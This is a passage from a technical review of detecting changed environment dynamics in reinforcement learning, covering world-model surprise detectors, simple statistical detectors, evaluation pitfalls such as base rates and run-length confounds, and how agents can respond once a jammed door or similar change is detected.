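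The moving limit works only with a well-trained model, because early in training the surprise exceeds the limit and the method flags everything as new. Zollicoffer and colleagues also concede that the inequality is a useful approximation and not a strict guarantee. With KL divergence, unlike ordinary distance, a detour can be shorter than the direct route, so the inequality can fail even when nothing has changed.

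### Broken doors and missing doors

The researchers tested the method on the 6×6 version of DoorKey, with changes from Balloch's NovGrid. In BrokenDoor, the correct key no longer opens the door. In DoorGone, an empty space replaces the door, and in LavaGap, lava surrounds the goal. Teleport moves the agent to a random place before it acts, and ActionFlip reverses the agent's movements. The agent played 300 episodes with each change, using a frozen policy.

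The comparison included RIQN, trained on a million normal transitions, and a simpler method based on *reconstruction error*. DreamerV2 can turn a code back into a picture. The simpler method produces one picture from the code predicted from the history and another from the code that includes the actual picture, then averages the difference between them over all pixels. The researchers tuned the thresholds of both competing methods to improve their results.

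| Measure | KL bound | Reconstruction error | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, unchanged environment | at most 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| AUROC, BrokenDoor | 0.939 | 0.784 | 0.920 |
| AUROC, DoorGone | 0.940 | 0.685 | 0.600 |
| AUROC, LavaGap | 0.732 | 0.765 | 0.760 |
| AUROC, Teleport | 0.992 | 0.959 | 0.950 |
| AUROC, ActionFlip | 0.991 | 0.962 | 0.890 |

BrokenDoor is the closest published test to the jammed door in the corridor, and an AUROC of 0.939 is strong evidence that surprise reveals such a change. However, the AUROC in the KL column uses only the left side of the inequality, so it measures how well surprise separates changed from unchanged steps but doesn't test the moving limit. The false positive rate and the delays are the evidence for the limit. The delays averaged about a tenth of a step or less in the four changes other than BrokenDoor.

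RIQN ranked the steps in BrokenDoor almost as well, so its main weakness there was the alarm rule. It raised false alarms on about half of all normal steps, and an operator would soon ignore it or switch it off. The reconstruction method had few false alarms but was worse at telling normal steps from abnormal ones, perhaps because an average over all pixels gives little weight to one tile.

LavaGap was the KL bound's worst result on DoorKey, and the only one where both other methods scored higher. All three methods scored between 0.73 and 0.77, so the difficulty probably comes more from the change than from any one detector. The weakness matters because lava is the only one of these changes that can kill the agent.

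### Where the bound did badly

In Atari games, the KL bound again had a false positive rate of at most 0.01, compared with 0.17 to 0.43 for RIQN, and it detected most changes almost at once. Its lowest score was 0.708, in *Boxing*, where the researchers disabled one of the agent's arms. The alarm in that game took 53 steps on average.

Its results on simulated robots were uneven. When the researchers made the joints of a four-legged robot stiffer, the AUROC was 0.51 and the alarm took about 100 steps. The other two methods were also no better than guessing. The model sees the robots only as pictures, and a stiffer joint probably changes each picture too little for the extra error to stand out from the model's usual error.

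With weak noise on the pictures of a walking robot, the KL bound scored 0.573 and RIQN 0.883. RIQN also reacted faster when the researchers made the pole heavier in CartPole, after 6 steps instead of 52. But RIQN's false positive rate in that task was 68%, so the short delay is weak evidence that it detects changes sooner. The KL bound ran over 1,000 times faster than RIQN on the robots because it doesn't need a separate forecast for every feature.

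The method doesn't suit every world model. In the game *Freeway*, its AUROC was at least 0.985 with DreamerV2 but between 0.68 and 0.88 with a transformer-based model. Diffusion models that generate the next image directly have no latent code to compare, so Zollicoffer and colleagues used reconstruction error for those.

### The back of the door

A world model learns from what the agent sees, and a good agent soon stops visiting most of its environment. In DoorKey, the agent walks from the left room to the goal in the right room and has no reason to turn round and look at the back of the door. The policy confounding experiments showed how such narrow routes affect what a policy learns, and these routes limit the world model in the same way.

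In the FakeGoal test, the researchers disabled the goal, so that an agent could reach it without completing the task. They counted a transition as new only if it involved the fake goal. By this definition, the KL bound's accuracy was 0.49, against 0.46 for reconstruction error and 0.21 for RIQN. The KL bound often raised its first alarm elsewhere, when the agent saw the door from a side it had not learned about. When the researchers trained the agent from both sides of the map, the KL bound's accuracy rose to 0.91.

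The first alarm was false as a sign that the environment had changed, because the door had always had a back, but it was correct as a sign that the model's predictions were unreliable at that point. The policy and value function also had little or no experience there, so their outputs may have been wrong without being stale. The alarm would be useful to an operator who wants to stop the agent whenever it enters a situation it has little experience of, but not to one who responds by sending a technician to look for a broken part, since there was none to find.

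The real change may also have triggered the alarm indirectly. An agent whose episode ends at the goal has little opportunity to look back, so disabling the goal probably led it to views it would otherwise have missed. The alarm would then correctly flag the run but point to the wrong cause.

Training from both sides helped because it covered more of the unchanged environment, and nobody has to predict what will break to do this. An engineer could train the world model on data from wide exploration even if the policy follows a narrow route. In a large building, though, complete coverage would take a lot of exploration, and some views would always remain unfamiliar.

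The policy's confidence is a poor substitute for this check. Zollicoffer and colleagues compared the model's surprise with the policy's entropy at several stages of training and found only a weak relationship. As at the jammed door, a policy can strongly favor one action while the model's prediction of the result is badly wrong.

### Changes tied to one action

A jammed door affects only the action that should open it. Mittag and colleagues tested a similar fault on the simulated spacecraft by changing the physics only when the agent fired the main engine. This fault was the hardest of the nine to detect. The transition model was again the best detector, but its AUROC was only 0.636, compared with 0.927 when the same change applied to every action.

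The low figure is partly due to the scoring, which counts every step after the fault begins as abnormal, including steps on which the agent doesn't use the main engine. Suppose a share $f$ of the steps shows the fault, and the detector is perfect on those and can only guess on the rest. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = f + \frac{1-f}{2} = \frac{1+f}{2}$$

This gives 0.636 if the agent fires the main engine on 27% of steps, so a good detector can still score low. In BrokenDoor, a stuck agent presumably keeps trying the door, so the fault shows in a much larger share of the later steps.

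A more serious problem was that the transition model's alarm threshold was too high for its good ranking to be useful to an operator. The threshold was the highest score in a set of normal flights, and the detector did not cross it in any of the 20 flights with the main-engine fault. Even when the physics changed for every action, the alarm took 297 steps on average out of a possible 334. A detector based on simple statistics of recent readings raised the alarm after 27 steps for the same change, although its AUROC was slightly lower at 0.899.

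### What a guarantee can promise

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, propose a way to set the threshold with a guaranteed detection rate. They train five networks to compress and reconstruct the next state, given the previous one. The reconstruction error is low for transitions that were common in training. They then set the threshold so that a share $\delta$ of the errors from normal transitions lies below it. The detector raises an alarm if all five errors for a new transition reach the threshold. According to the paper, this guarantees that it detects a share $1-\delta$ of abnormal transitions.

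With $\delta = 0.05$ and a single network, 95% of normal errors lie at or above the threshold. If errors after a change tend to be at least as large as normal ones, the detector will catch at least 95% of changed transitions, as guaranteed. But it will also raise an alarm on 95% of normal transitions. A detector that fired at random 95% of the time would give the same guarantee. With five networks whose errors are independent, all five would reach the threshold on 77% of normal transitions. This reduces false alarms, but by the same reasoning it also weakens the guarantee.

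Recordings of normal behaviour show how often a detector will raise a false alarm, but not how often it will miss a change, because that depends on a change nobody has seen yet. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that the guaranteed detection rate comes with a high false positive rate and name this as a subject for further work.

*Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (2021) gives the opposite guarantee. Its method monitors transitions and rewards, keeps the false alarm rate below a user-set limit $\alpha$, and minimises the worst-case detection delay. The expected delay is shorter when the new behaviour differs more from the old, and the difference is greatest in cases like a door that always opened and now never does.

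The detector did fairly well if we ignore its threshold. Prashant and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes in each of four control tasks. They left half of the episodes unchanged, and in the other half they either altered physical properties such as gravity and mass or disturbed the agent's actions. The detector's AUROC for these changes was between 0.73 and 0.81, higher in all four tasks than an earlier ensemble of dynamics models, which scored between 0.65 and 0.80.

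### Do two simple statistics work as well?

All these models take time to train, and they can make mistakes of their own. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, ask how much of this machinery is necessary. Their detector looks at the last ten values of each sensor reading and calculates only two numbers. One is the mean. The other is a *kernel similarity*, which compares the latest value $x_{10}$ with the nine before it:

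$$k = s\,\exp\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{9}(x_{10}-x_i)^2\right)$$

The constants $s$ and $\sigma$ set the scale. The mean responds to a lasting shift in level, and the similarity responds to a change in how the signal moves. An *isolation forest* then scores the two numbers together. This standard method gives a high score to points that a few random cuts can separate from the rest.

In a long corridor, an agent that moves one square per step has a sum of $1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + 9^2 = 285$. With $s = 1.5$ and $\sigma^2 = 100$, its similarity is 0.09. An agent stuck at a door for ten steps has a sum of zero and a similarity of 1.5, the highest possible value. DEEDEE could therefore detect that the agent is stuck without a model of how doors work, although the agent would have to bump into the door several times first.

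Most of the tests added noise to either the observations or the transitions, with each noise value depending on earlier ones. DEEDEE scored higher than the ensemble of dynamics models in 23 of these 24 tests. It also beat DEXTER, a predecessor that calculates 794 statistics per window, in 16 and tied in one. Training DEEDEE took 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for the dynamics models and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

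But the dynamics models scored higher on four of five severe changes to the physics of Reacher, a simulated robot arm, with scores between 0.95 and 0.99 compared with 0.65 to 0.72 for DEEDEE. In the fifth case, a change in the body's mass, DEEDEE scored 0.72 and the dynamics models 0.56.

DEEDEE's success suggests that detection doesn't always need a large model. Simple statistics of recent readings also did well in tests by Mittag and colleagues, where their average AUROC of 0.839 was second only to the transition model's 0.874. But the small training set favoured DEEDEE in its comparison with other detectors. Each detector had only 45 training episodes, which is very little for an ensemble of neural networks, and Aljaafari and colleagues used another 100 to tune $\sigma$.

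Statistics of this kind also lack the information needed to detect some changes. In ActionFlip, an agent that chooses to turn left turns right instead. Its first few headings may look normal, because turning right was common in training. Only a detector that uses the agent's chosen action can catch the mistake, and the KL bound's AUROC for this change was 0.991. A statistical check that takes little compute makes sense as a first alarm, but it can't replace a model when a familiar result follows the wrong action.

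### Does the change matter?

Operators usually want to know whether the agent's values are still right, which they can't tell from a prediction error. The KL bound detected black cars in *Freeway* as reliably as invisible ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 for both, although changing the cars' colour doesn't change the game's rules. It also scored at least 0.99 when the deadly monkeys disappeared from *Kangaroo*, which makes the game easier. These detections count as successes in a test of novelty detection, but some would be false alarms to an operator who cares only about lost reward.

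A policy can ignore a coin that never affected its choices, but DreamerV2 has to reconstruct the whole picture, so its training encourages it to represent the coin. That training also makes it sensitive to irrelevant details such as wallpaper. A change that doesn't make a game harder can still lower an agent's score, since Delfosse and colleagues found that many agents lost points in games that had become easier.

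In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) examined what prediction error measures in video models. They rendered a ball that fell towards either a solid platform or a gap, and then either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. In both settings, V-JEPA2 had a higher average error when the ball stopped. This is correct over the gap, because a ball cannot stop in mid-air. But over the platform, the error was lower when the ball passed through the solid surface than when it landed.

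A threshold on V-JEPA2's prediction error, set using separate scenes, wrongly flagged about 69% of the physically possible clips. In three other models, which predict the results of actions, the error rose when the action was wrong, as it should, but it also rose after a harmless change of colour. V-JEPA2 had to predict 36 frames from 12, which is much harder than predicting the next step in a familiar gridworld, so its errors don't cast doubt on the DoorKey results. But in a rich visual environment, a large prediction error is weak evidence that the rules have changed.

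Even a real change in the dynamics may not make an agent's training obsolete. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) built 60 variations of *Pac-Man*, *Pong* and *Breakout*. In some they added random noise to the transition probabilities, so that a ghost could occasionally make a move that had been impossible. In others they changed how the ghosts or the opponent's paddle behaved. They trained some agents in the original game and others in the changed one, then compared how both performed in the changed game.

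In several *Pac-Man* variations, agents trained in the original game earned more on average than agents trained in the changed game, with 500 agents of each kind. They tended to do as well or better when both kinds had explored similar situations, and worse when their own training had missed situations that mattered in the changed game. An alarm about changed transitions is therefore not enough to conclude that an agent trained under the new conditions would do better. The study doesn't test a detector, and it doesn't show that the changes were harmless, since both kinds of agent earned less when there was more noise.

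Some important changes don't affect the image predictions. If the goal square stopped giving a reward but the episode ended as usual, the images would be the same as before, and so would the KL bound, because it compares only encodings of images. DreamerV2 also predicts rewards, so an operator who records the actual rewards could check those predictions separately.

One way to connect surprise with value is to compare the value of the square the agent expected to reach with the value of the square it actually reached. At the jammed door, the discounted difference is 0.081, the size of the TD error. For a door that has only changed colour, the difference is zero if the value function ignores colour. An operator could therefore treat surprise as a sign that something has changed and the TD error as a first estimate of whether the change matters.

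That estimate comes from the old value function, which may itself be wrong in the new situation. Suppose the doorway now leads to an unfamiliar room with no way out, and the network happens to assign its first square a value of 0.9. The TD error is zero even though the square's true value is zero, so an operator who dismissed every surprise without a TD error would dismiss this one.

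## How can a detector be tested before it is trusted?

Most detection scores so far come from tests with a few changes the researchers chose. An operator who plans to rely on an alarm needs to know how often it will be wrong and how late it will come. The most common test score, AUROC (AUC in some papers), doesn't directly measure either.

### Measures that can disagree

The *false positive rate* is the share of normal cases that set off the alarm. A case may be a single step or a whole episode. AUROC can also be read as the probability that a randomly chosen changed case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. *Detection delay* is the number of steps from when a change could first be observed to when the alarm goes off.

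AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but an operator has to pick one. Suppose 90% of the steps after a change score higher than any normal step, and the other 10% look exactly like normal steps. The AUROC is high, at 0.95. But a threshold that catches 95% of the steps after the change must catch half of those that look normal, so it also flags half of all normal steps. Something similar happened in the spacecraft tests by Mittag and colleagues. When an engine kept repeating one command, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.919, but a threshold that caught 95% of the steps after the fault also flagged 51% of the normal ones.

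A detector with a good AUROC can still be slow to raise an alarm. Across all nine faults, the top-ranked transition model took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334 to raise one, while the detector based on simple statistics took 49.

A short detection delay means little if the detector raises alarms all the time. When Zollicoffer and colleagues removed the door from DoorKey, RIQN had the shortest average delay, 0.066 steps, but also by far the most false alarms. *NovPhy* (2023), a testbed for physical reasoning, guards against this by counting a trial as correct only if the agent reports the change after it happens and raises no alarm before it.

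Average delays also depend on how researchers treat changes that the detector misses. Mittag and colleagues record a miss as the full 334 steps, so a detector that reacts at once in half the runs and never in the rest has the same average, 167, as one that always takes 167 steps. Reporting the share of missed changes separately is clearer. The average also depends on when the count starts. If the door in the corridor jams while the agent is at J, the agent has no evidence of it until its third move. Mittag and colleagues count from the moment the fault begins, whereas Zollicoffer and colleagues count from the first step at which the agent could observe the change, so their delays are not comparable.

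### Scores that drift with time

In many tests, the steps before a change count as normal and the later steps as changed. Aljaafari and colleagues label their data this way. So do Danesh and Fern, who start each change at a random step, calculate the AUROC for each run and average the results. A step counter would get a perfect AUROC in every such run, even with a random start, because every changed step comes later than every normal one.

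Mittag and colleagues tested detectors on flights in which nothing changed, pretending that a fault had begun a third of the way through. A detector should have an AUROC of about 0.5 on this test. One that measures how quickly similar trajectories drift apart had an AUROC of 0.81, because its output tends to rise during any flight. The researchers then compared each output after a real fault with the output at the same step of a normal flight that had the same random seed. The trajectory detector's average AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54, while the transition model's fell only from 0.94 to 0.87.

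### What a false positive rate of 1% means

If a detector raises a false alarm on 1% of normal steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an episode of 100 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

To bring the share of episodes with a false alarm down to 1%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.01%. In practice, false alarms often cluster, so fewer episodes have one. If they always came in runs of ten at the original rate, about 10% of episodes would have one. An operator can't tell from the rate per step alone whether alarms cluster, so a test should also report the rate per episode.

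Ahmed and colleagues reduce isolated false alarms by raising an alarm only when the score has stayed above the threshold for three frames in a row. If each frame had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of three in a row would be one in a million. Real scores are correlated across frames, so the benefit is smaller, and the rule delays every correct alarm by two frames.

Even a low rate per episode can produce mostly false alarms if changes are rare. Suppose 1 episode in 1,000 has changed, and a detector catches 95% of changed episodes while raising an alarm in 1% of unchanged ones. In a million episodes, it will raise 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

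$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.087$$

or about 9%. Catching every changed episode would raise this only to 9.1%, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

People often neglect how rare the event is when they evaluate a detector, a mistake called the *base-rate fallacy*. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces the warning about this fallacy in computer security to a 2000 paper by Axelsson. Erbacher calculates that a detector that raises false alarms on 0.37% of data packets would produce about 443,000 false alarms an hour on a large network. If each analyst checked 12 alarms an hour, checking them all would take nearly 37,000 analysts per shift.

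Erbacher also found that researchers define "false alarm rate" in conflicting ways. Some divide false alarms by all normal cases, others by all alarms, and a few papers use the share of attacks the detector missed. For the detector in the example, these definitions give 1%, 91% and 5%.

Test sets can hide the problem because they contain far more changes than real use would. In *NovelCraft* (2022), a dataset for detecting novelty in images, roughly a quarter of the frames in a typical novel episode show something new. At that frequency, 97% of the example detector's alarms would be real. One of the dataset's evaluation thresholds requires 80% of alarms to be real. A detector that meets this threshold when changes occur in a quarter of cases can still be right in only about 1% of its alarms when they occur in 1 case in 1,000.

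A jammed door stays jammed, so the operator can check whether the alarm repeats. If the example detector raises an alarm in two consecutive episodes, the probability of a real change rises from 9% after the first to about 90% after the second, assuming false alarms are independent between episodes. But false alarms can also have lasting causes, such as a view of the back of the door that was missing from the training data.

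### Setting a threshold without knowing the change

Choosing the threshold that performs best on known changes can make a detector look better than it is, because the changes that matter are supposed to be unanticipated. A threshold that works well for a jammed door may be too high for a door that sticks one time in ten. The common measure "false positive rate at 95% detection" is useful for comparing detectors, but an operator can't use it to set an alarm, because calculating its threshold also requires scores from the changed environment.

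Normal episodes are enough to set a limit on false alarms. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) chooses a threshold that keeps the expected number of alarms within what people can examine, such as one a minute. An operator with 1,000 episodes a day and time to examine one false alarm a day needs a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1% per episode. If a detector raises no alarm in $n$ independent normal episodes, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. After 30 episodes without an alarm, the rate could therefore still be about 10%, and showing that it is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000.

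A detector's false-alarm rate also has to be measured on new data, because it can differ from the rate its threshold was set to give. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested monitors for simulated robot arms, setting the thresholds to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs. On new runs, the false-alarm rate was about 7% for a simple progress monitor and 26.5% for one that used the policy's internal features.

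The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how much harm each one does. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated this rate for a system that stops the robot and starts again after every alarm. Between 11% and 14% of runs failed. Even if a detector recognised every failure immediately, the harm from unnecessary restarts would outweigh its benefit once it raised false alarms in more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs.

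If a failure could injure someone, an operator may reasonably accept more false alarms. Römer and colleagues normally require both of their scores to cross a threshold, which still caught 91% of failures. They suggest an alarm on either score when speed and a high detection rate matter most. A team should choose its rule before the final test. In an independent audit of Römer and colleagues' system, a measure that combines accuracy with speed fell by 0.04 on average, and by 0.15 on one task, when the auditors chose the settings on one half of the test runs and scored them on the other.

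### A step counter that predicts failure

That audit appears in *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026), one of three papers from late 2026 that examined a more basic flaw. In many robot tests, a successful run stops as soon as the robot finishes, while a failed run continues to the time limit. Failed runs are therefore longer, which gives a monitor more opportunities to raise an alarm.

A monitor with no information about failures can seem to detect them if failed runs last longer than successful ones. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) reported a median length of 13 steps for successful runs and 28 for failed runs, where a step is a moment when the robot's policy plans its next movements. A monitor whose score is pure noise and crosses the threshold on 2% of steps would raise an alarm in 23% of runs that last 13 steps and 43% of runs that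 last 28. They found that the number of steps alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues got the same score from a step counter, since all 262 of their failures ran to the limit of 220 steps.

Li, Fan and colleagues calculated how well a timer can do. Let $F_S(\tau)$ and $F_F(\tau)$ be the shares of successful and failed runs that have ended by step $\tau$. A timer that raises an alarm after step $\tau$ catches $1-F_F(\tau)$ of the failures and stays quiet in $F_S(\tau)$ of the successes. The average of the two, called balanced accuracy, is

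$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + F_S(\tau) - F_F(\tau)\right]$$

which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. With the best choice of $\tau$, a timer could reach at least 0.76 in 21 of 25 published sets of robot runs. In a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, a timer calibrated only on successful runs reached 0.971, while the system by Römer and colleagues reached 0.712. In Sentinel's chair-pushing test, a timer scored 0.90 and the GPT-4o monitor 0.95, a difference that 20 runs are too few to confirm.

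To test the cause, Li, Fan and colleagues ran 816 new episodes with a frozen robot policy and changed only the stopping rule. The timer scored 0.500 when every episode ran for the same length and 0.965 when successful episodes stopped early. This is strong evidence that the stopping rule produces the effect. Timers are still useful, since a run that takes far too long usually has a problem, but a more complicated detector should get credit only for what it adds to a timer.

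### What the remedies leave out

One remedy is to score only a *fixed prefix*, the first few steps, which every run reaches. Li, Tan and colleagues compared four monitors on 500 runs. Their AUROCs were between 0.84 and 1.00 over whole runs, but between 0.44 and 0.63 over the first five steps, where none was distinguishable from guessing. Only 14 runs had failed, so the monitors may have had some ability that the test was too small to detect.

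A test that uses only a fixed prefix of each run can't measure whether a detector catches failures that appear later. The prefix can't be longer than the shortest run, which covered only 16% to 24% of the maximum length in four of the five tasks that Li, Fan and colleagues audited. If an agent needs 15 steps to reach a jammed door, a five-step prefix contains no evidence of the jam, and even a perfect detector would score 0.5.

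The second remedy is to compare only episodes that are still running at a given step. These have all lasted the same number of steps, so a counter gives them the same score. Li, Tan and colleagues applied this to a harder set of 500 runs with 51 failures. One monitor reworded the robot's instruction and measured how much the robot's planned actions changed. It scored about 0.6 from the first step to the seventh. Two other monitors scored between 0.70 and 0.79 by about step 12.

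By then, however, the quick successes have dropped out, so the comparison measures only how well a monitor separates failures from slow successes. The groups also shrink. In one chair-pushing test, only two successful runs were still going a quarter of the way to the limit, which is too few to score.

Running every episode for the same number of steps removes the difference in length, but the agent then has to act after reaching the goal, and its behaviour there may be new to the detector. Another option is to give less credit for late alarms. On such a measure, a timer calibrated on successful runs never did significantly better than the system by Römer and colleagues, although a timer with the best possible setting could still have beaten it on two of the five tasks.

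### A test for a door-and-key agent

The length problem is extreme in DoorKey, where a normal run may take 20 steps but an agent at a jammed door continues to the limit of 640. Any score that tends to grow with time will separate the two, so a sound test has to include a step counter as a baseline and compare detectors at several fixed steps, using only the episodes still running at each step.

The team should set the detector's threshold using only normal episodes, then freeze the agent, the detector and the threshold before the test. A different group can then choose the changes to the environment, so that nobody adjusts the detector to suit them. The test should include changes that matter and changes that don't, both on and off the agent's usual path.

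| Condition | Example | Expected loss for the frozen agent | Desired response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | New episodes under the old rules | None | No alarm |
| No change, unfamiliar view | The agent starts behind the door | Possibly some | A warning about unfamiliarity, scored separately |
| Harmful, on the path | The right key no longer opens the door | The whole reward if there is no other route | Alarm |
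| Harmless, on the path | The floor near the door has a new colour | None, if a check confirms it | No alarm |
| Harmful, off the path | A door on an alternative route jams | None until the agent needs that route | Detection by deliberate checks |
| Helpful, off the path | A wall panel opens a shorter route | A missed improvement | Detection by deliberate checks |
| Harmless, off the path | A wall in an unused corner has a new colour | None | No alarm |

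The expected losses are guesses until the team measures them. A new floor colour, for example, changes no rules but might still make the policy choose worse actions. For each condition, the team should record the frozen agent's return before and after the change, and the return of an agent trained in the changed environment. In the corridor, these returns are 0.6561, 0 and 0.4305 for the jammed door, and 0.6561, 0.6561 and 0.81 for the open panel. Without the third figure, opening the panel would seem not to matter, because the frozen agent's return stays the same.

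Reporting these losses beside the detection results can change how a detector is judged. Danesh and Fern found that changes in physics usually reduced their agents' reward more than sensor faults did. In the spacecraft task, the average return fell from 213.5 to 185.8 with sensor noise and to 81.0 with altered engine power. RIQN was better at detecting sensor faults than changes in physics, so its average score across all changes made it look better at preventing losses than it was.

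The changes should also affect different parts of the environment. None of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues mapped tested a change in the observation mechanism or in how the agent's policy is carried out. In DoorKey, mirroring the camera image would test the first, and making an action sometimes fail to execute would test the second.

Each changed episode should be paired with an unchanged one that has the same layout and random seed. Some doors should be jammed from the start and others should jam partway through. If a door jams after the agent has passed through it, the agent has no evidence of the jam, so the episode shouldn't count as a miss. In the other jammed-door episodes, detection delay should be measured from the first failed attempt to open the door and reported with the reward lost before the alarm.

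## What can be done once a mismatch is detected?

An alarm is evidence that something has changed, but it doesn't show what the agent should do next. The agent can stop, hand control to a person or a backup controller, plan again with a corrected model, or start learning again. The table compares these responses for an agent at square d, in front of the jammed door.

| Response | What it needs | Main risk | Result at the jammed door |
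|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | A place where standing still is safe | The task stays undone | A return of 0 |
| Hand over | A person or backup controller that can do the task and is available in time | Help comes too late, or the backup relies on the same door | 0.81 if somebody frees the door at once, less with every step of waiting |
| Replan | A model of the environment and a correct diagnosis | The correction is wrong | 0.3487, by way of route B |
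| Resume learning | Rewards, time and room for mistakes | Repeated accidents and lost skills | 21 bumps before a Q-learning agent first turns back |

### Stopping and handing over

Whether stopping is acceptable depends on where the agent is. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* contrasts an inspection robot with a rover on another planet. If the inspection robot has a faulty joint, it may only need to reach a safe spot and wait for a mechanic, because further experiments could worsen the damage or endanger nearby equipment. The rover can't expect a mechanic, so it has to keep adapting even if this puts more strain on its parts.

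Waiting for help makes sense only if help comes soon. At d, the agent is three steps from the goal through the door and eleven by route B, so waiting for a repair is faster than taking route B only if the repair takes fewer than eight steps.

A backup controller can take over faster than a person, but if it is a second network trained in the same corridor, it would probably push the same door. A handwritten rule such as "go back to J and take route B" would work, provided somebody has recently checked that route B is open. A request for help can also come too late. In the first ask-for-help experiments in CoinRun, the agent made most of its requests after it had already passed the coin.

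### Why a planner can correct every value at once

A planner stores the effect of each action separately from each square's value. After the bump, it changes one entry in its model, so that "forward at d" leads back to d instead of to the doorway. It then applies the Bellman equation in sweeps, each of which recalculates every square's value from the previous values of its neighbours.

| Sweeps completed | Value of J | Value of c | Value of d |
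|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6561 | 0.7290 | 0.8100 |
| 2 | 0.6561 | 0.6561 | 0.6561 |
| 4 | 0.5314 | 0.5314 | 0.5314 |
| 6 | 0.4305 | 0.4305 | 0.4305 |
| 8 | 0.4305 | 0.3874 | 0.3487 |

At first the old values keep one another high, because each square still borders others that look valuable. Each sweep discounts them further, until route B becomes the best option at J. After eight sweeps all three values are correct, and the agent hasn't taken another step. If ten other rooms led to J, further sweeps would correct their values too.

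A model-free agent has no such entry to change. Each real step corrects only the estimate for the action just taken, so the agent has to unlearn the route to the door one square at a time.

### When the correction is wrong

A planner also spreads a mistaken correction to every value. *NovGrid* (2022) includes a change that makes an action take effect only after several repetitions. If the door now needed two pushes, a planner that gave up on it after one failed push would take route B from then on and earn 0.4305 per run instead of 0.5905. The frozen agent would get through because it keeps pushing.

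The agent should therefore sometimes try again. If $p$ is the probability that the next push opens the door, pushing once more before taking the detour is better than leaving at once when

$$0.81\,p + 0.9 \times 0.3487\,(1-p) > 0.3487$$

This holds for any $p$ above about 7%, because a failed push costs only one step.

Systems differ in how much evidence they need before they change the model. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) introduced WorldCloner, which needs only one observation. Each of its rules has a condition, an action and an effect. The condition is a range of values, such as the positions from which "forward" moves the agent. If the effect differs from the rule's prediction, the program splits the range and adds a rule for the exception. The neural policy still has to retrain, and DreamerV2 recovered from the changed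 key sooner in the paper's tests, so correcting the model quickly doesn't guarantee the fastest recovery.

*Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (Maity, Modak and Toso, 2026) presents a more cautious algorithm, which chooses how much old data to use for each state and action separately. It starts with data from the current period and adds earlier periods one at a time, as long as a single set of transition probabilities could explain all of them. It then solves the Bellman equation for the resulting model. Under the paper's formulas, one failed push is never enough to rule out the old data, because the uncertainty after a single observation is too wide.

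They tested this in a simulated environment with 200 state-action pairs. When one reward and one set of transition probabilities changed between periods, the algorithm's loss over the last 40 periods was 65% lower than if it had used the same length of history for everything. When four of each changed, the loss was 28% lower. However, the algorithm has to know when changes can occur, and it receives random samples of every action in every state, whereas an agent stuck at a door gets samples only from the squares it can reach.

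Neural world models are harder to correct because they have no separate entry for each door. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) changed the rewards in one region and found problems with both large and small stores of past experience. A large store kept feeding the network outdated data. Emptying the store made the network forget the rewards it had learned elsewhere. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) removes old samples only in the neighbourhood of new ones. With this change, three deep model-based methods, including DreamerV2, adapted to local changes in reward. At a jammed door, the same approach would delete the records of the door opening and keep those of route B.

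### Prediction errors that restart training

If nobody can correct the model by hand, an alarm can restart training automatically. The system in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* does this with DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2. While the robot works, the world model predicts the next 15 steps, and the system later compares the predictions with what happened. For each sensor reading $x$, the error is

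$$e_t = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{15} \left|\hat x_{t+i} - x_{t+i}\right|$$

The system averages its prediction errors over all readings and also calculates the prediction error for the reward. If either number moves more than three standard deviations from its running average, training starts again, using only experience from after the change. Training ends when the prediction errors, the reward and the network's internal losses have settled.

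| Robot | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-legged walker | Half the gear ratio in one random joint | Less than 10,000 steps (2 minutes), to slightly below the old reward |
| Simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot | Three motors in one hind leg limited to a third of their speed | About 5,000 steps (4 minutes) to a stable gait |
| Real model car | Move from simulation to the laboratory | About 10,000 steps (8 minutes) to stable driving, and 40,000 to the simulated level of reward |
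| The same car | Socks on the rear wheels | About 10,000 steps, to a slightly lower reward |

These recoveries were quick, and the system needed no signal that anything had changed. But the car crashed before it adapted, and in one run with the four-legged robot, training never settled and the system ended the attempt. The paper acknowledges that reinforcement learning has to make a mistake several times before learning to avoid it, and that such unconstrained exploration usually rules out real-world use.

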